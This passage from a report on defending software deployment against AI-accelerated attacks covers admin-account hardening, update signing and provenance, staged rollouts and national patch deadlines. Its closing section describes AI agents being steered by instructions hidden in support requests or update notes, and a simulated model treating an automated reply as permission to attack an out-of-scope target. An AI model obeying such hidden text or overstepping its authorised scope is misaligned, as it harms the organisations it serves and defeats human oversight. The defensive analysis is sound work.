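If a software maker needs only 30 days to release a patch, most users would have it before an equally capable open-weight model appeared, but if the maker needs 135 days, many might not. The calculation also favors defenders, because it leaves out the time Anthropic needs to find and check the flaw. Even in the best case, the remaining 10% of machines would be exposed.

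## Protecting the systems that deploy software

Restricting AI models gives software makers time to fix flaws, but it does not stop an attacker who has stolen an administrator's password. Organisations can make these passwords harder to steal and less useful to a thief. They can also limit how many machines a bad instruction reaches and prepare to rebuild the machines it damages.

### Administrators' accounts

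A week after the attack on Stryker, CISA (2026) urged organisations to adopt three precautions that Microsoft had just published for Intune, and said the same principles apply to other endpoint management systems.

One protection is least privilege, which gives administrators only the rights their jobs require. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to limit both what each administrator can do and which devices they can manage. If eight regional teams each managed an equal share of 80,000 devices, a thief with one regional account could wipe at most 10,000. These limits don't constrain a Global Administrator like the one the Stryker intruders reportedly created. Microsoft therefore recommends that few people hold such roles and that they activate the roles only for a limited time. A thief would then have to activate the role first, which can require a fresh login or someone else's approval.

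Phishing-resistant sign-in makes an administrator's account harder to steal. When a login uses a code sent to a phone, an attacker can capture the code on a fake login page and immediately use it on the real one. A passkey or hardware security key prevents this because its response works only for the genuine web address. But after login, the browser keeps a token so that the administrator doesn't have to log in again, and malware on the administrator's laptop can copy that token. Microsoft recommends separate, better-protected computers for administrators' most sensitive work. It also recommends controlling who can grant permissions to applications. In the ConnectWise break-ins, the intruders used applications' credentials.

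The third precaution is to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping devices, running scripts and installing apps. According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, even a Global Administrator's request needs another administrator's approval. The rule also covers commands that a program sends directly to Intune, so an intruder can't avoid it by bypassing the console.

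There are several gaps:

- A company has to create a separate policy for each type of action, so protecting only wipes leaves scripts available to an attacker.
- The protection for scripts covers only Windows devices.
- Intune doesn't notify approvers about new requests, which expire after three days, so an urgent repair can stall unless someone phones a colleague.
- A badly planned policy on administrators' roles can block the changes that the approval system itself needs.

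The approval must also come from a second account, but one person could control both. According to the description of the Stryker attack that Fixed Intel reposted, the intruders had at least two accounts, the administrator's and the new one. Two accounts alone would not have been enough, because approvers must belong to a designated group. But a Global Administrator can normally change who belongs to such groups, so companies should also restrict those changes and raise an alarm when one happens.

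A year before the attack, CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025) recommended requiring a second administrator's approval. If the reported method is right, either Stryker had not turned this on for wipes or the intruders found a way to approve their own request.

It is hard to say how many companies use these controls. The security consultancy TrustedSec describes administrators who manage Intune from the laptop they use for everyday browsing, with permanent rights and no second approval. This is an expert's description of bad practice and doesn't show how common it is. The firm's hardening guide recommends removing permanent rights and requiring a second approval on the first day, and setting up separate administrator computers within four weeks.

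Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* argues that the March advice secures administrators' access but doesn't fully address the wider architecture. "Tier 0" means the systems that control everything else, such as the servers that hold a company's accounts. The wider architecture matters because an intruder who controls the account system can often undo the protections on Intune. None of the three precautions would have stopped the attacks on Windows' update server, because CVE-2025-59287 let attackers in without an account.

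### Signatures and build records

An attacker who goes through a software supplier has to get customers' machines to accept a harmful update. Digital signatures make this harder. The supplier calculates a short fingerprint of the update file and signs it with a private key. Each customer's machine checks the signature with the matching public key and rejects the file if it has changed since it was signed. An attacker who controls only a server that distributes updates therefore can't alter them without being detected.

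A signature does not protect against harmful code that is already in the file when the software maker signs it, as happened at SolarWinds. Keeping the signing key in a secure hardware device would not have helped there, because the attackers did not need to steal it.

Build provenance is a record of how a program was built, including its source code and build system. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard, defines three levels of provenance. Level 1 requires that a record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build from others and keep the signing key away from the build's own steps.

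A related framework, in-toto, covers the whole sequence of steps in producing software. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out. A customer's machine can then check that every step happened and that the files that left one step are the same as those that entered the next. If someone swaps a file between testing and packaging, the records won't match.

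Neither framework shows that the code is harmless, and even the malicious TanStack packages had valid certificates of origin. A second team can catch some of the remaining attacks by compiling the same source code on a separate system and comparing the two programs. This would probably have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, which was not in the source code. But the comparison works only if the same source always produces an identical file, and many programs need extra work to meet that condition.

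| Where the attacker makes the change | Does the signature reveal it? | Does provenance reveal it? | Does an independent rebuild reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a server that passes updates on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On the attacker's own computer, published with a stolen token | Often not | Yes, if customers insist on a record from the project's build system | Yes |
| Inside the build system | No | Usually not | Yes, if the second system is clean |
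| In source code that a maintainer has approved | No | No | No |

The last row describes the kind of attack that GPT-6 Astra completed in AISI's simulation. Only a more careful review of the code would have stopped it.

The Update Framework, or TUF, limits the damage when someone steals a key. It divides signing among four roles instead of relying on one key that can approve everything. The *root* keys decide which other keys to trust, and the software maker keeps them offline. The *targets* keys approve the update files. The *snapshot* key signs a list of the current versions, so that an attacker can't combine old and new parts, and the *timestamp* key regularly confirms that the list is recent. The last two have to be on a server to work, so they are the easiest to steal. A thief with only those two can hold back updates for a while but can't make machines accept a new file.

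TUF can also require several people to sign an update. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has an independent 5% chance of stealing each of five keys. The attacker has about a 23% chance of stealing enough keys to approve an update if one is enough, but only about a 0.12% chance if three are required. The calculation fails if all five people keep their keys on laptops in the same fleet, because an intruder who controls that fleet could take them all. Requiring several signatures also doesn't stop a backdoored update if all five people sign whatever the build system gives them.

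The case for these frameworks rests mainly on reasoning about known attacks. Good measurements of how many attacks they have prevented are lacking.

### Releasing an update in stages

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad update only if someone notices the problem in time. In a fleet of a million machines, for example, the first 1% might get the update immediately, the next 9% a day later and the remaining 90% a day after that. If the company notices a fault and stops the release within six hours, the update reaches at most 10,000 machines, whereas without stages it could have reached all million. A fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed computers on arrival, is easy to notice this quickly. The SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for almost nine months, so no practical delay between stages would have contained it.

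The same schedule delays an urgent patch by two days for 900,000 machines. The company could shorten the gaps, but it would lose some protection.

| Gap between stages | Machines reached by a fault noticed after six hours | Delay for the last group |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 10,000 | 48 hours |
| 8 hours | 10,000 | 16 hours |
| 4 hours | 100,000 | 8 hours |
| 2 hours | 1,000,000 | 4 hours |

The best gap is therefore slightly longer than the time the company needs to notice a fault. If six hours is enough to notice one, a 24-hour gap gives no more protection than an eight-hour gap.

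Whether a company should release updates in stages depends on how likely an attack is during the delay. Suppose it has a million machines and updates 10,000 on the first day, 90,000 on the second and 900,000 on the third. If one update in 1,000 disables every machine it reaches, releasing an update to all the machines at once disables 1,000 of them on average. Using stages reduces that to 10, provided the company catches a bad update on the first day, and so saves 990 machines. But the stages also leave 90,000 machines unpatched for an extra day and 900,000 for two, or 1.89 million machine-days in total. Dividing 990 by 1.89 million gives about one in 1,900. If attackers would break into more than one in 1,900 unpatched machines each day, the company loses more by waiting. This calculation treats a disabled machine and a hacked one as equally bad, which they may not be.

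When attackers needed weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, that daily risk was close to zero for the first two days, so staging added almost no danger. Mythos Preview wrote eight working Firefox exploits from patches in about 12 hours. The risk now depends much more on whether attackers can reach the machine. It could easily exceed one in 1,900 a day for an internet-facing server with a flaw that needs no login, but may not for an office laptop behind a firewall. A company could put its exposed servers in the first group and keep the longer schedule for laptops, but then those servers would also be the first to get a faulty patch.

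An intruder may be able to skip the stages. In many products, a stage is a group of devices that an administrator has defined, so anyone with that administrator's rights can send an update to every group at once. A wipe command normally doesn't go through update stages either. The delay constrains an intruder only if a separate system enforces it. For example, a release server with its own administrators could refuse to sign the order for the next group until a day has passed and the first group is working normally. The managed machines would also have to reject orders without that signature, or the intruder could bypass the release server.

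### Shorter deadlines for patching

Governments have started to shorten their patching deadlines, partly because of AI. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and put off less important ones. Inside Privacy lists the four questions that set the deadline:

- Can outsiders reach the affected machine?
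- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give full control of the machine, or only partial control?

If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether anyone has already broken in. Paubox reports deadlines of two weeks or two months for less serious flaws. The least serious can wait for the machine's next major upgrade.

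The check for earlier break-ins is important because even patching within three days can be too late. Attackers were exploiting the flaw in Windows' update server within a day of the full patch's release, so an organisation that met a three-day deadline could have patched a server after someone had broken in. CISA recommends collecting evidence from the machine before installing the patch, since a restart can erase traces in its memory.

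The directive is meant to free up time as well as speed up patching. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, only 1% of the flaws at one large agency needed a fix within three days, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

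Current practice gives him some reason for doubt. A Verizon report cited by CyberScoop found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days, about 14 times the new limit. However, these figures cover organisations in general, while the directive binds only federal agencies.

Agencies have to follow the new deadlines from 7 December 2026, so it is too early to measure their effect. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for US government use, requires providers to adopt matching rules from the same date, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. It had planned to make these rules mandatory in June 2027. Providers must also assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. This seems sensible now that AI models can write so many exploits.

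Deadlines elsewhere vary widely.

| Standard | Which flaws | Time allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's directive | Those that meet all four criteria | 3 days | Binding on US federal agencies |
| India's CERT-In | Exploited flaws in internet-facing systems | 12 hours | Advice |
| Cyber Essentials, UK | High-risk and critical | 14 days | Condition of a government-backed certificate |
| Earlier NCSC guidance, UK | Any on internet-facing systems | 5 days | Advice |

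The Indian figure comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws*, and Mondaq notes that the guidance has no statutory force. The 14-day rule is years old, but since April 2026 a company automatically fails the whole Cyber Essentials assessment if it misses that deadline or leaves multi-factor sign-in off for any cloud service that offers it, according to *Two answers now fail Cyber Essentials outright* (Heaton, 2026).

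According to The Stack, the earlier NCSC guidance also gave companies a week to update operating systems and applications, and advised them to test updates and consider releasing them in phases. In December 2026, Adkins wrote in *How quickly should you install security updates?* that the NCSC now recommends patching internet-facing systems within hours. The agency had already warned in May of a coming "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency advises installing updates automatically by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems. The agency also recommends hot patching, which replaces part of a running program without a restart.

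The illustrative two-day rollout just fits within CISA's three-day deadline if the company starts on the first day, but it can't meet a 12-hour deadline. To start the last group within 12 hours, the company could wait at most six hours between stages, and a fault that took slightly longer than that to notice would reach 100,000 machines.

A company can sometimes act both quickly and cautiously by taking a vulnerable server off the internet or switching off the faulty feature within an hour, then installing the patch in stages. CISA's directive allows a longer deadline when a measure like this lowers the risk, and the Indian guidance accepts mitigation as well as a patch. However, a hospital can't always disconnect a server that its staff need.

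### Limiting and surviving a destructive command

If an intruder gets past all of these controls, a limit on mass commands can still save most of the fleet. Suppose a company with 56,000 employees, as many as Stryker has, gives each one a laptop, then wipes and replaces it after four years. The company would wipe about 40 laptops a day. A limit of 100 wipes an hour would rarely interfere with that work, but an intruder could wipe only 300 devices in three hours instead of nearly 80,000.

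The limit must also apply to scripts and app installations, since an attacker can use those to erase a disk too. The console's administrators must not be able to change it alone, or an intruder with their access will raise it first. For a cloud service such as Intune, Microsoft would be well placed to enforce the limit. Neither CISA's alert nor Microsoft's March advice includes such a limit, so the case for it rests on arithmetic like this rather than results.

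Network segmentation works well against a worm that moves from machine to machine. The Toronto worm's test network had no such internal divisions. Segmentation also keeps an intruder on an office laptop from reaching the management server, as long as the server's console accepts connections only from administrators' computers. But the managed machines still need a connection to that server to receive instructions, and harmful instructions can travel over the same connection. A company can reduce this risk by running a separate server, with separate administrators, for each part of the network, though it then has more servers to patch.

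How fast a company recovers from a wipe depends on what the intruder could not reach. If the company uses its management system to set up new laptops, it can't rely on that system until the intruder is gone. It needs another way to reinstall the wiped laptops, such as clean installation files kept offline. It also needs a few emergency accounts that work without an app on a managed phone, which some logins at Stryker required.

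Reinstalling 80,000 laptops by hand would take 100 technicians 40 days if each restored 20 a day. A company that has decided in advance which 5,000 people need a working laptop first can have those people working again within three days.

Offline backups protect the data itself. If the usual management system can also control the backups, an intruder who takes over that system can erase them along with the originals. A backup kept off the network avoids this, but it is only as recent as the last time someone connected it. Companies also need to keep older copies, since the M.E.Doc attackers had a backdoor in place for more than ten weeks before NotPetya, and a backup from that period could have contained it. Past attacks support this advice, but they don't show how many days of disruption each measure saves.

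### AI in patching and deployment

AI models can draft patches, and OpenAI has sent proposed fixes for the Linux kernel to its maintainers. Models might also help companies install patches by checking which machines use the faulty component, testing the patch against the company's own programs and watching the first group for trouble. The hope, not yet tested by measurement, is that this could cut the time needed to notice a fault from six hours to one. Stages could then follow each other after slightly more than an hour, and the last group in the illustrative fleet would get the patch after little more than two hours.

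Even a big improvement in patching would leave other weaknesses open. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, the NCSC's annual review of November 2026 concluded that automated patching will help but can't repair insecure foundations. The review found no real-world case of AI making a new kind of attack possible. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, attacks on remote services, phishing, or the misuse of valid accounts. The first two often depend on unpatched flaws, but the last two don't, so faster patching would do little about them.

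The NCSC also expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from defensive AI. Smaller organisations could benefit if their suppliers build it into ordinary products, but this would make them even more dependent on those suppliers' central systems.

To install patches without waiting for a person, an AI agent needs administrative rights over the deployment system. Its account then becomes another administrator account that an attacker can steal. An attacker may also be able to deceive the agent by hiding instructions in text that it reads, such as a support request or the notes that come with an update. The agent could also exceed its authority without an attacker's involvement. In AISI's simulation, Astra sometimes took an automated reply as permission to attack a target that was out of scope. If an agent made the same mistake after requesting permission to update a million machines,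 it could cause an outage like CrowdStrike's while trying to help.

The precautions for human administrators also apply to agents. A company can let an agent patch a small test group by itself, but block it from wiping devices and require a person's approval before an update goes further. The approver must have time to review each request, because someone who receives 200 a day will soon approve them out of habit.

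Using a second AI agent as the approver saves time but may add little protection. Suppose each agent misses 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% get past both, but if they run on the same model and the same tricks fool them, up to 10% do. A simple program that rejects any order affecting more than a fixed number of machines would miss subtler attacks, but hidden instructions in a support request would have no effect on it.
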